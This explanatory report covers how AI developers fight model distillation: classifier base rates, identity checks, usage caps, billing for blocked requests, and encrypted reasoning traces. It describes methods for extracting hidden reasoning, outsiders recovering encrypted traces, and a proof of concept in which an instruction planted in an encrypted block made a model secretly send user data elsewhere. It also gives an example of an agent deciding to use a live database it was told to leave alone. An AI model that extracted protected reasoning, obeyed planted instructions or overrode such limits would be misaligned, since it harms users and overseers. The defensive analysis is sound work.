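Suppose a developer has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to distillers. Its classifier catches 90 percent of the distillers and wrongly flags one in every thousand legitimate accounts, a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. These numbers are invented, but most engineers would consider this a good classifier.

It flags 900 distillers. It also flags 0.1 percent of the other 9,999,000 accounts, which is 9,999. The share of flags that are correct is

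$$\frac{900}{900 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.083$$

or about 8 percent. Eleven out of twelve flagged customers have done nothing wrong, because the honest accounts outnumber the distillers by almost 10,000 to one and even a tiny error rate produces many errors. If an analyst needed 15 minutes to review each flag, the whole list would take about 2,700 hours.

A second check can help a great deal. Say that it keeps 90 percent of the distillers it sees and only 1 percent of honest accounts, and that its mistakes have nothing to do with the first classifier's. Of the 900 distillers, 810 remain. Of the 9,999 honest accounts, about 100 remain. Now

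$$\frac{810}{810 + 100} \approx 0.89$$

so 89 percent of the flags are correct, and an analyst could review them in under 230 hours. The price is that 190 of the original 1,000 distillers get through, where the first classifier alone would have missed 100.

Before any check, the odds that an account belongs to a distiller are 1 to 9,999. The first classifier flags distillers 900 times as often as honest accounts (90 percent against 0.1 percent), so a flag raises the odds to about 1 to 11. A positive result on the second check multiplies those odds by 90, to about 8 to 1. To reach the same result with one classifier, the developer would have to reduce its false positive rate to about one in 90,000. Confirming that rate would require a sample of several hundred thousand accounts known to be honest.

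The starting odds that an account is distilling matter as much as the classifiers do, and no developer knows them exactly. If all 24,000 of the fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's February post had been active at the same time among 10 million accounts, about 68 percent of the accounts flagged by the first classifier alone would have been distillers. A developer facing a large campaign can therefore act on weaker evidence than one in a quiet month. It can roughly estimate the odds by reviewing a random sample of flagged accounts and counting the distillers.

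### When two checks make the same mistake

The jump from 8 to 89 percent depends on the word "independent". The second check has to be right about honest accounts that the first classifier has already flagged, and these are unusual accounts. Suppose that the first looks for heavy usage and the second for repetitive prompts. Only 1 percent of all honest customers may send repetitive prompts, but heavy users often rely on automated scripts, and scripts repeat themselves. If the second check keeps 30 percent of the honest accounts that the first one flagged, 3,000 of them remain:

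$$\frac{810}{810 + 3{,}000} \approx 0.21$$

Four out of five flags are then wrong, even though the second check's average false positive rate is still 1 percent. A developer that tested the two checks separately would not notice the problem, because finding it requires measuring the second check on accounts that have failed the first.

Checks are more likely to be independent if they measure things with different causes. How many tokens a customer uses has little to do with whether the customer's card also appears on forty other accounts, so usage and payment make a better pair than usage and repetition. But Stripe's figure suggests that ordinary multi-account abuse also creates payment links. If one in six of all accounts has such links, a check for them will still flag about 1,670 of the 9,999 wrongly flagged accounts, and about a third of the final flags will be correct. The other two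 thirds may deserve a ban for abusing free trials, but counting them as distillers would badly overestimate the amount of distillation.

Grouping accounts can turn a poor test into a good one. A test of prompts might flag 60 percent of distillers' accounts and 5 percent of honest ones, which would make it useless on its own among 10 million accounts. But suppose a developer applies it to linked groups of 20 accounts and treats a group as suspect if at least eight are flagged. If the results for each account are independent, the developer would suspect about 98 percent of distillers' groups and about three in a million honest groups. This improvement explains why developers put so much work into linking accounts, but it depends on that independence. Twenty accounts at one honest firm may all run the same software, and if that software sends prompts that trigger the test, all 20 will be flagged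 together.

A distiller that has read the advisory can also make the checks fail together. It knows that developers watch for accounts that start at full speed and accounts that use more than their subscriptions would suggest, so it can avoid both checks by keeping every account slow. It then needs more accounts to collect the same amount, which gives the developer more chances to link them by comparing registrations and payments, unless the distiller can keep those separate too.

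### Honest customers who look like distillers

Some kinds of legitimate customer are more likely to be mistaken for distillers. eSecurity Planet cautions that heavy business use can produce some of the same signals as distillation and that high volume alone doesn't prove distillation. For example, a large firm may give 5,000 employees access to a model on the same morning, all from one network and one payment account, with a common set of instructions written by the IT department. This use shows most of the signs of a coordinated network, but the firm has a known identity, a contract and a contact person the developer can call.

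Benchmarkers, the people who test models and publish scores, may not have any of these. A graduate student with a new math test might open an account, send 10,000 problems overnight, ask for the full reasoning and never come back. The student would probably run several models for comparison. SecureWorld names benchmarking as one of the cases where such rules can produce both false positives and false negatives. The prompts help somewhat, since many benchmarks are public and a developer can recognize their questions, but it won't recognize questions from a new benchmark.

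Reseller and aggregator accounts are active around the clock and cover a wide range of subjects. A distiller can go unnoticed in an aggregator's volume, or can make the whole aggregator look suspicious. Developers can look for blocks of near-identical requests, which stand out from the varied topics and styles of thousands of unrelated users. To find them, a developer has to examine the prompts, not just the usage totals.

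Some customers have permission to distill. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that some developers, including OpenAI, provide distillation tools to enterprise customers. A hospital group that pays for such a tool to build a small model for its own records will send long series of similar prompts and save all the answers. Nothing in the traffic distinguishes this from adversarial distillation. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members have an interest in stopping distillers, took care in its brief not to discourage authorized distillation or other legitimate uses.

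Academic work can fall between a distillation campaign and ordinary use. According to Interconnects, the research institute Ai2 trained its Olmo models partly on the outputs of closed models, and distillation through commercial APIs has always been a gray area. A classifier that flagged Ai2's requests as distillation would be correct, but the developer would still have to make a policy decision about whether to treat them as a violation, which more data on the account would not settle.

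In doubtful cases, a developer can ask the customer what the requests are for. A benchmarker can point to a university page and an enterprise to its contract. Stronger identity checks at registration would let the developer answer some of these questions in advance. But a distiller that is asked learns which account has attracted attention, and it may have moved its requests to another account by the time anybody reads the reply.

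## How do developers limit who can query a model, and how much?

A check at registration can stop a distiller before it collects any answers. Access controls and query limits, two of the measures that the NSA, CISA and FBI took from ATLAS, work this early, but each company sets its own rules for both.

### Region, ownership and identity

The broadest rules concern where a customer is. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and since September 2025 it has also excluded any company that is more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in a country it doesn't serve. Without the ownership rule, a Chinese laboratory could register a subsidiary in Singapore and sign up as a Singaporean customer. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China in July 2024, and Google does not include mainland China in its list of places where developers can use the Gemini API. These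 three companies and xAI also forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs, but the ban doesn't stop customers who are willing to break their contracts.

A developer can enforce a regional rule by checking network addresses, phone numbers and the country where a payment card was issued. Ownership is harder to check. The developer can ask for a company's name at sign-up, but finding out who owns a small firm in a third country may take a lawyer several days, which is too much work for a $20 subscription. A distiller can also avoid an ownership check by signing up as a private individual.

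Developers use identity checks to try to tie each account to a real person. In April 2025 OpenAI started asking organizations for a government ID from a supported country before they could use its most advanced models through the API. One ID could verify only one organization every 90 days, so an operator who wanted 1,000 verified organizations at once needed IDs from 1,000 people. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and start-ups, the routes that people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Such programs often come with discounts or free credits, which would attract anyone who needs accounts in bulk.

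Gray-market suppliers sell ways around almost all of these obstacles. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists account farms, platforms that supply phone numbers for sign-up checks, and brokers who create false credentials. Tom's Hardware adds that most participants handle only one or two steps in this supply chain. A distiller can therefore buy an account that has already passed the checks instead of forging credentials itself.

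Some developers now require applicants to appear on camera for a live check. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, writes that when fake IDs fail these checks, agents travel to low-income countries and recruit people to complete the verification in person. Because the face and the passport are then both genuine, a developer can only discover that somebody else controls the account from how it is later used.

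Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes criminals who avoid registration by taking over existing AI accounts, then resell the access. Okta sells identity software, so it has an interest in the subject. One victim's bill reached nearly $1 million before anyone discovered the fraud. A stolen business account can be more useful to a distiller than a new one because it may already have a verified owner, a good payment record and high usage limits.

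### How much a cap costs a distiller

In June 2026 Anthropic told US lawmakers about a campaign by operators it linked to Alibaba. According to Uren, they made 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April 22 and June 5, through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts:

28,800,000 ÷ 25,000 ≈ 1,150 exchanges per account

Over 45 days, this is about 26 exchanges a day. A programmer who spends three minutes on each exchange would pass that number in an hour and twenty minutes. As in the February campaigns, a cap low enough to restrain the average account would also have stopped many honest customers.

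A lower cap would not have ended the campaign either. If a distiller wants $E$ exchanges and gets $n$ of them from each account before it runs into a limit or a ban, it needs $E/n$ accounts. If each account costs $K$ to obtain, the accounts cost

$$K \times \frac{E}{n}$$

in total. Halving $n$ doubles the number of accounts, and whether that hurts depends on $K$. The table uses the size of the Alibaba campaign with two invented prices. An account at $2 might need only an email address and a rented phone number, while one at $100 might need a person to stand in front of a camera.

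| Exchanges from each account | Accounts needed | Cost at $2 each | Cost at $100 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,152 (26 a day for 45 days) | 25,000 | $50,000 | $2.5 million |
| 576 (13 a day for 45 days) | 50,000 | $100,000 | $5 million |
| 51 (26 a day for 2 days) | 562,500 | $1.1 million | $56 million |

For comparison, 28.8 million exchanges of 2,000 tokens would cost $576,000 at $10 per million tokens. If accounts cost $2 each, halving the cap adds $50,000 to that bill, a small sum for a company training a frontier model. If they cost $100 each, it adds $2.5 million. People can get past identity checks, but the checks still help, mainly by raising the price of an account.

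Fast bans have a larger effect than tight caps, and they don't slow down honest customers the developer never suspects. Anthropic has closed some accounts less than two hours after they began an attack, according to 许's article *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. At the Alibaba campaign's pace, an account that lasts two hours may yield only a handful of exchanges. A distiller could get more by running the account at full speed from the start, but that is itself a warning sign.

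The argument is weaker if accounts cost the distiller little. Tom's Hardware reports, from Qian's research, that some accounts enter the gray market at no cost because their sellers bought them with stolen cards, and that others come with free API credits. In those cases $K$ can be close to zero or even negative, since a new account can come with free tokens. A transfer station can also spread the cost of an account over many customers besides the distiller. A developer can give free credits only after an identity check, or make them too small to be worth collecting.

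### Subscriptions and the API

On a flat-rate subscription, a usage cap determines the lowest price a distiller can pay per token. If a $200 subscription allows 100 million tokens a month, a distiller that uses all of them pays $2 per million. Halving the allowance doubles that price to $4. On the API, a limit on requests per minute slows a distiller down but doesn't change the price per token.

Subscription caps are one of the few limits that raise a distiller's costs directly. Resellers reportedly split a single $200 Anthropic Max plan among dozens of people, which works out to $5 each for 40 users. The plan's usage allowance stops them from splitting it among 400. Anthropic cited account sharing and reselling among its reasons for adding weekly limits to its subscriptions in August 2025, on top of allowances that reset every five hours.

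API limits usually rise as a customer spends more and its account gets older. In OpenAI's 2025 schedule, a customer reached the highest tier after paying $1,000 in total and waiting at least 30 days from its first payment. The waiting period is more useful against distillers than the spending requirement, which deters them little because the $1,000 buys tokens they wanted anyway. If a developer bans an account after ten days, the account never reaches the higher limits, so the distiller has to work within the low ones or hold some accounts for a month before using them. Google's 2025 schedule for the Gemini API similarly combined spending with a waiting period.

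### Stricter terms for newcomers

To protect Claude's reasoning, Anthropic now also limits what new accounts can do, according to its help page *Preserved thinking*. On four models, including Claude Opus 5.5, API accounts created on or after August 31, 2026 can't edit the earlier part of a conversation that contains Claude's reasoning, while older accounts still can. Anthropic started with new accounts because it sees the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse there.

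Because of the cut-off date, existing customers don't have to rewrite software that depends on such edits. But the date also makes accounts created before August 31 more valuable to distillers, and thieves and account farms may already have some. Anthropic closed this gap on its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, by applying the rule to all API accounts, old and new.

A developer can also restrict everyone by default and lift the restrictions for customers who prove who they are. Anthropic does this for cybersecurity work, where its safeguards often interrupt legitimate specialists. Its Cyber Verification Program has offered three levels of access since October 6, 2026, and excludes free accounts. Anthropic asks applicants to give details about themselves and their organization, describe their security work, and state that they have the security controls required for the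 level they want.

The program is meant to prevent hacking, not distillation, but the same design could suit benchmarkers, who could verify themselves once and then send large batches of questions without losing their accounts. The developer would have to keep checking verified accounts, because account brokers would want to sell them.

### Charging for blocked requests

Developers also use classifiers to block individual requests, such as attempts to make a model reveal its hidden reasoning. A distiller can reword a blocked request and try again. Until September 2026, retrying cost very little on Claude. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explained that Anthropic didn't charge for the input to a request that a classifier blocked before the model produced any output.

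*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since tightened usage limits for accounts that keep trying to extract Claude's reasoning. Since September 24, Anthropic has also made repeated attempts more expensive by again charging for requests that its safeguards block, provided that the safeguard involved has a false positive rate below 0.1 percent.

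Suppose that a request contains 10,000 tokens of input, at $5 per million, and that one attempt in 50 gets past the classifier. Each attempt costs 5 cents. When blocked requests were free, the distiller paid 5 cents of input for each success. Now it pays for the 49 failures too:

50 × $0.05 = $2.50

The input for each success costs 50 times as much. If the classifier improves and only one attempt in 500 gets through, that cost rises to $25. Charging for blocked attempts therefore makes distillation more expensive as the classifier improves, whereas with free retries the classifier only delays a patient distiller. The tighter limits add another obstacle, because a distiller needs another account to escape them. The charge doesn't deter someone who pays with a stolen card, since the victim gets the bill.

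Classifiers can block honest customers by mistake, and those customers now pay for answers they never receive. For most, the amount is small. If a company spends $50,000 on input for a million similar requests and classifiers wrongly block 1,000 of them, a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, the company wastes $50.

But mistakes don't fall evenly. A company that makes a mathematics tutor has to ask Claude again and again to explain how it reached an answer, which resembles an attempt to extract its reasoning. If such companies account for 2 percent of legitimate requests and the classifier blocks 5 percent of theirs and nobody else's, the overall rate is

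0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001

or exactly 0.1 percent. The average looks excellent, while the tutoring company loses one request in 20 and pays for it.

Badly written software can multiply the loss. Bricken and colleagues warned developers in June that resending a refused request triggers the block again, because the offending text is still in the conversation. A user whose program automatically retries ten times would now pay for ten refusals. The retries might also look like a persistent attack and trigger the tighter limits.

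According to 许, Anthropic acknowledges that the charges affect legitimate users who come too close to the boundary, and says they are meant to make persistent attacks uneconomic. Under the 0.1 percent condition, Anthropic doesn't charge for blocks if the safeguard's error rate is higher than that. This is reasonable protection for the average customer. The tutoring company would be better protected if Anthropic applied the condition to each type of customer, or refunded charges for blocks that a reviewer found to be wrong. Anthropic measures the error rate itself, so customers can't check whether a particular safeguard meets the condition.

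The charges are probably not meant to make money, since Anthropic says its defenses have cost it "meaningful revenue" by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. At $10 per million tokens, each trillion would have brought in $10 million. The company admits that doing nothing would be easier, because defenses are expensive and distillers are paying customers.

### When another company has the customer

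All of these checks are harder to apply when the customer signs up through another company. In a February 2026 memo to a House committee, quoted by TechInformed, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using "new, obfuscated methods" to evade detection, including third-party services that masked where accounts came from. Cloud platforms don't necessarily apply the developer's rules. When OpenAI cut off API traffic from China in 2024, Microsoft said eligible customers there could still use OpenAI's models through Azure cloud data centers outside the country.

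The large platforms have some checks of their own for Claude. In late 2025 Amazon asked customers of Bedrock, its service for AI models, to describe their intended use before they first called an Anthropic model. Microsoft required a paid Azure subscription with a billing account in a country where Anthropic sold its models. Google Cloud required customers to enable Claude in its catalog and accept the accompanying terms. A shell company with a working payment card and a plausible description of its business could meet all of these conditions. The checks mainly leave a billing record that investigators can use later.

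A developer can still enforce some rules without knowing the customer's name. Anthropic applies its restriction on new accounts to its direct customers, Bedrock accounts, and projects on Google Cloud's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry. To do this, it needs to know only when the account or project began.

Developers can go further by linking a customer's cloud account to a verified applicant. A security company that uses Claude through Anthropic's platform on Amazon's cloud can apply to the Cyber Verification Program by opening a free Anthropic account, entering its Amazon account number and creating a special role inside the Amazon account. Only someone who controls the Amazon account can create that role, so this step shows that the applicant controls it. Amazon Bedrock customers can apply only if they have Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. A developer could use the same kind of link against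 distillers, for instance by setting lower limits for unlinked cloud accounts.

Aggregators have less reason to check who their customers are, because they sell quick access to many models. In 2025 a customer could start using OpenRouter with an email address and prepaid credit, which could also be bought with cryptocurrency. For a time, however, OpenRouter offered OpenAI's o3 model only to customers who supplied their own OpenAI API key. Each customer therefore had to pass OpenAI's organization check, and OpenAI could apply its limits to each one separately. This removes much of the convenience of an aggregator, but it is the simplest way for a developer to see who is sending the requests.

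In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to make their foreign resellers do the same. The proposal mainly covered rented computers. A transfer station needs very few of these because it only passes text back and forth, so a rule aimed at distillation would also have to cover access to models.

Uren doubts that such rules would achieve much, because he expects the gray market to adjust to anything short of an outright ban. The United States came close to a ban in 2026, when it placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Uren thinks these probably would have kept Chinese distillers out, but only because they kept out nearly everyone else. Anthropic announced on June 30 that the government had lifted the controls.

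## How do developers keep a model's reasoning from being copied?

Identity checks and usage limits reduce the number of answers a distiller can collect. Developers can also limit what a distiller can learn from each answer, and they guard the reasoning trace most closely. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tested how much traces help in training a student model. Both strengthened their protection of traces in the second half of 2026, after outsiders found ways around it.

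### What a trace teaches

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, by Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, gives the example of a model finding the largest prime divisor of 8,139,881. The one-line answer is that the number equals 1,627 × 5,003, so its largest prime divisor is 5,003. The reasoning trace behind that answer is about 36,000 characters long and records the model trying one prime after another until one divides evenly.

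A student needs those steps because a language model does a limited amount of calculation for each token and solves long problems by writing down intermediate results. A summary such as "I tested primes in order until one divided the number" gives the method but leaves out nearly all the steps, including the wrong turns and how the model detected them. The trace is also longer, and Panfilov and colleagues recovered roughly five times as much reasoning from full traces as the providers showed in their summaries.

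Anthropic measured the difference by training student models on outputs of Claude Opus 4.8 that included either full reasoning traces or summaries. It tested the students on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automated tests that check whether a fix works. Training on full traces led to a score of 80.4 percent (402 problems), and training on summaries led to 71.8 percent (359 problems). The gap is about three times what chance would typically produce between two tests of this size, so the full traces almost certainly helped. The student trained on summaries was still good at programming, but how much the summaries contributed depends on how well it could program before that training.

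OpenAI ran a similar comparison, focused on cybersecurity, for its November report. The fullest account is *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The teacher was a GPT-6 Astra-class model working on programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI trained two copies of the same student, one on the summaries that customers can see and the other on the full traces. It then gave both a short round of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The table gives their percentage scores at the highest reasoning limit, about 520,000 tokens by OpenAI's weighted count.

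| Test and stage | Student trained on summaries | Student trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench, after | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro, before reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro, after | 30.6 | 38.4 |

The full traces helped in all four comparisons, but the reinforcement learning helped more. It raised the SEC-bench Pro score of the student trained on summaries from 1.5 to 30.6 percent, while the student trained on full traces scored 13.3 percent without it. A distiller that can run its own reinforcement learning can therefore make large gains without the traces, although one that had them would still score higher after the same training.

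The advantage of full traces also depended on how many tokens the students could use to reason. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0 percent on ExploitBench after reinforcement learning, while the one trained on full traces scored 13.6 percent. This is likely because full traces teach a student to reason at length, so it runs out of tokens before it finishes. If so, traces are most useful to a company that can afford to let its own model reason for a long time.

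OpenAI concluded that protecting traces limits how much a student model can learn, and it plans to repeat the test with other students and training methods. It treats the copying of traces as a safety problem as well as a commercial one. ExploitBench measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in browsers and similar software, but the training material came from permitted, defensive work. A student can learn such skills from the traces without learning to refuse the dangerous requests its teacher would refuse.

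### Summaries and encrypted traces

The simplest protection is to show customers a summary instead of the trace, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all do.

Distillers have tried to reconstruct a model's hidden reasoning from the output they can see. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed and write it out step by step. The resulting explanation may differ from the reasoning Claude actually used, but it can still serve as training data. In a later phase of its campaign, Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct the actual reasoning traces. A distiller can also reconstruct reasoning without the teacher, by using a model trained on public traces to expand an answer and its summary into a plausible long trace. Student models improve when they train on these expansions, so summaries make a distiller's data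 worse without making it useless.

The model itself also needs more than a summary. An agent fixing a bug may send 50 requests in a row, and the model needs the detailed plan it made at the start. The API typically doesn't store the conversation, so the customer's software resends all of it with every request. If the software had only summaries to send, the model would lose most of its earlier reasoning at each step. Providers therefore give the customer the full trace in encrypted form. The software stores the trace and returns it with the next request, and the provider decrypts it for the model.

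Encryption stops the customer from reading the block, but the model has to read it and can therefore repeat it. The secrecy of a trace thus depends on the model's behavior as well as on the encryption key, which is why Panfilov and colleagues call encrypted reasoning "only ever semi-hidden."

### How outsiders recovered encrypted traces

In August 2026 Panfilov and colleagues, a group led by the ELLIS Institute Tübingen that included researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reported that they could recover encrypted traces from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models as ordinary text. They did not have to break the encryption, because the providers had not tied each encrypted block to the conversation it came from.

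To check how complete the recovered traces were, the researchers gave each model 120 programming contest problems and compared the length of each recovered trace with the number of reasoning tokens the provider had billed for. The median ratio was 1.00 for all three providers, and between 82 and 89 percent of the traces came within 5 percent of the original length. Invented traces would be unlikely to match the original length so often, though equal length does not prove that the words are the same.

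Panfilov and colleagues credit an earlier researcher, Green, with showing in May that the blocks could be moved between conversations. They say the providers did not at first acknowledge any security implications. All three companies responded quickly when Panfilov's group reported its own results before publication, and the attacks no longer work.

The campaign that OpenAI disclosed on September 30 was already under way by then. OpenAI says the operators did not break its encryption, compromise a database or reach stored user conversations. They manipulated their interactions with the models so that the models reproduced protected reasoning. According to 日本時事新聞, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 such requests on July 24 and 25 alone:

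16,000 ÷ 4,000 = 4 requests per user

OpenAI did not say how many of these attempts succeeded. No reasonable usage cap would stop an account that sends four requests in two days. OpenAI could recognize this campaign only by the content of the requests or by what the accounts had in common.

The Tübingen group also found a risk to ordinary customers. Programmers often publish records of their agents' work, and these can include encrypted blocks that the programmers can't read. The researchers decoded 315,320 blocks from 6,708 public records and found 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials, including 62 API keys and 33 passwords. Someone who had removed every password from the visible text could still have published one inside a block. A distiller could also have taken traces from these records that somebody else had paid for, without causing unusual traffic on the provider's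 best models.

### Tying a trace to its conversation

To close the gap, providers now check where an encrypted block came from. A standard way to do this is to attach a tag to each block:

$$\text{tag} = F_k(\text{trace},\ \text{earlier conversation},\ \text{model})$$

Here $F_k$ is a function that turns all its inputs into one short string, and only someone with the secret key $k$ can compute it. When a customer's software returns the block, the provider recomputes the tag from the conversation it receives. If anyone has changed even a comma in an earlier message, the two tags will differ. Customers can't forge a matching tag because they don't have $k$. Panfilov and colleagues describe the providers' fixes similarly, saying that a block is now valid only in the conversation that produced it and only for the same model.

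Anthropic's version, preserved thinking, bans editing the earlier part of a conversation that contains Claude's reasoning. OpenAI introduced its equivalent with GPT-6.2 in November. Customers can still change an earlier message, but the API then discards all the reasoning after it.

OpenAI also prevents older models, which have weaker protection, from reading the reasoning traces of newer ones. Otherwise, a trace would be only as safe as the weakest model that could read it, however well OpenAI trained its latest model to keep its reasoning private.

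The check can also include the customer's organization. Panfilov and colleagues write that the providers appeared to use a single global key, which would make a block issued to one customer valid for any other. If the provider adds the organization to the inputs of $F_k$, no other organization can use the encrypted blocks in a company's published records.

### Refusals and classifiers

A tag can't stop a customer from sending an ordinary follow-up message that asks the model to repeat the reasoning it has just produced. Every customer must be able to add messages, so the provider has to judge what each message asks for.

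OpenAI trains its models to recognize and refuse questions meant to draw out their reasoning. According to 日本時事新聞, its training examples include attacks that worked in the past. The models must still answer ordinary requests for an explanation. A student who asks why 8,139,881 is not prime should learn that it equals 1,627 × 5,003. That explanation is enough for the student but much less useful to a distiller than the model's 36,000 characters of trial division.

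Training a model to refuse is never completely reliable, so OpenAI also uses classifiers. One set checks incoming requests for attempts to extract reasoning. Another checks the model's output and blocks any reasoning that has leaked into it. The provider has an advantage in this second check because it can compare the output with the original reasoning trace.

The output check covers tool calls as well as the answer. When an agent saves a file or runs a search, the model writes the file's contents or the search terms, and the customer's software receives them. This text could leak reasoning traces even if the visible answer contained none. O'Shei (2026) notes in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that OpenAI scans this text before it reaches the customer.

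Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier to recognize extraction attempts. In a typical two-stage design, a classifier that needs little compute reads all the traffic and passes anything suspicious to a slower, more accurate one. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%*, reports that the system has a false positive rate below 0.1 percent and that Anthropic considers it about as robust as the safeguards that stop Claude from helping to make biological weapons.

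These measures protect traces but not final answers or grades. OpenAI relies on its contract to protect those. Under usage policies that took effect on November 20, customers who want to build a substitute for OpenAI's models may not use its models or their outputs to create training data, grade or rank answers, or select data. The policies also explicitly forbid attempts to extract protected reasoning, including on someone else's behalf, which gives OpenAI clear grounds to close an account.

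### What the companies measured

OpenAI tested its defenses by having six AI models attack them. Each model had access only to what an outside customer would see, and adapted its approach to the responses it got. The table gives the average success rates reported by 日本時事新聞 and, for each rate, the number of attempts one success would take.

| What the attacker wanted | GPT-6 Astra, defenses at its September release | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated defenses |
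|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from earlier requests | 54.0% (about 2 attempts) | 0.2% (500 attempts) |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% (about 4 attempts) | 0.9% (about 110 attempts) |

The rate for reasoning from earlier requests fell by a factor of 270, and the rate for reasoning from the current request fell by a factor of about 25. History checks may explain much of the difference, since they protect reasoning from earlier requests, while the current request relies mostly on refusals and classifiers. Reasoning from earlier requests is now harder to copy than reasoning from the current one, though it used to be easier.

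The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the defenses, because the model changed too, and GPT-6.2 Astra might have leaked less even without the new measures. OpenAI has begun to apply some of them to GPT-6 Astra, and testing that model again would show how much they contribute. The share of honest requests that the defenses block matters as much as the success rates, because a model that refused every request would reduce the success rate to zero. 日本時事新聞 points out that OpenAI's report does not give that share.

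An automated test also covers only the attacks that its attackers think of. Mascellino (2026), in *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*, reported on October 27 that Xint, a company that uses AI to look for security flaws, had found another way to obtain raw traces from OpenAI's best models. The flaw was in compaction, a feature that shortens long conversations, and it became public four weeks after OpenAI described how it had disrupted the July campaign. Any feature that handles encrypted reasoning can create a new way to extract it, so a success rate of 0.2 percent holds only until somebody finds a new attack.

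Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". The company bases this on "early evidence". The number of tokens extracted is a more relevant measure than an attack success rate, since the student model learns from those tokens.

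But the range from 90 to 99 percent is wide. If distillers had been taking 100 billion reasoning tokens a month, a 90 percent fall would leave them 10 billion, half the size of the fine-tuning set for the open model Olmo 3, while a 99 percent fall would leave them 1 billion.

Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognizes. If some distillers have switched to a method that its classifiers miss, their tokens drop out of the total and the defenses look better than they are. 日本時事新聞 adds that the estimate covers Anthropic's own platform, so distillers who moved to Claude on another company's cloud would also seem to have disappeared. Anthropic and OpenAI each measured their own products, and Anthropic's estimate and OpenAI's test make up for some of each other's weaknesses. OpenAI knows exactly how many attacks it ran, although they were artificial. Anthropic observed real distillers but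 may have missed some.

### What customers lose

History checks cause the most trouble for developers of agents, because their software often edits old messages for good reasons. Suppose an agent reads a test log of 20,000 tokens at step 10 of a 50-step task. If the log stays in the conversation, the software sends it again with each of the 40 remaining requests:

40 × 20,000 = 800,000 tokens

At $5 per million input tokens, that costs $4, although many providers discount repeated text. Software can avoid most of this cost by cutting the log down to the few lines that matter.

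With GPT-6.2, if the software shortens the log at step 40, the API discards all the reasoning after the cut. At 2,000 tokens of reasoning per step, the model loses about 30 steps of reasoning, or 60,000 tokens. It then has to work some of this out again, which takes time and costs money, and its answers may get worse. Software that trims old material after every step would cause this loss repeatedly. According to 日本時事新聞, replacing old messages with a summary or changing the settings partway through has the same effect.

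OpenAI recommends that developers only add to a conversation and never rewrite it. Those who need to shorten it can use OpenAI's own compaction feature, which keeps the later reasoning. This can work for new software, but it requires redesigning existing agents and makes them more dependent on OpenAI. If an agent switches to a cheaper model for easy steps, that model may also be unable to read the trace. Anthropic lists two drawbacks of its own defenses: some developers had to change their software, and it charges for blocked requests.

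O'Shei's main objection is that customers need to see what their agents are thinking. They pay for the reasoning tokens, and he argues that the reasoning, while not completely reliable, is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong. For instance, a company may have told an agent to leave its live customer database alone. If the agent writes in its trace "the test database is empty, so I'll use the live one", a reader can stop it before it does damage. Without the trace, the first sign may be the command that deletes the records. A summary might include the change of plan, but the customer can't tell what a summary has left out.

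Hidden text can also be used against customers. In a proof of concept, Panfilov and colleagues planted an instruction in an encrypted block in a shared session. When another user continued the session, the model treated the instruction as its own earlier reasoning and wrote a program that secretly sent the user's data elsewhere. Nothing in the visible conversation revealed this. The providers' fixes should prevent it, but customers have to take that on trust because they still can't inspect the blocks.

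There is also a safety argument for hiding reasoning, in addition to the commercial one. According to Panfilov and colleagues, models tend to leave harmful details out of their answers but not their reasoning. A provider that published every trace would therefore publish some of what its safeguards are meant to withhold. But the same researchers regret how little outsiders can learn about models whose reasoning is hidden. While the traces were readable, people could check long-standing guesses about how the models reason, including how they think about their own alignment or the system grading them. The researchers consider it an open question whether providers should encrypt reasoning at all.

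A provider could meet some of these objections by showing full reasoning traces to vetted customers and researchers, much as Anthropic relaxes its safeguards for verified cybersecurity specialists. The provider would then have to trust them not to leak or resell the traces.

### How far the advisory goes

The NSA, CISA and the FBI recognize the value of reasoning traces, but press accounts of their advisory list few measures designed to protect those traces. The measures from ATLAS are broad enough to include summaries, refusal training and tests like OpenAI's, and the advice to watch for suspicious prompts can cover attempts to draw out reasoning. The accounts don't mention encrypted traces, checks on a conversation's history or limits on which models can read a trace.

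The agencies want developers to identify suspected distillers and then give them answers with shallower reasoning. This affects few honest customers if the identification is accurate, but it doesn't work against a distiller that goes unnoticed. The companies' encryption and history checks apply to every customer they cover, suspected or not. They therefore also work against an account that sends four requests and then stops, but they require honest developers to rewrite their software too.

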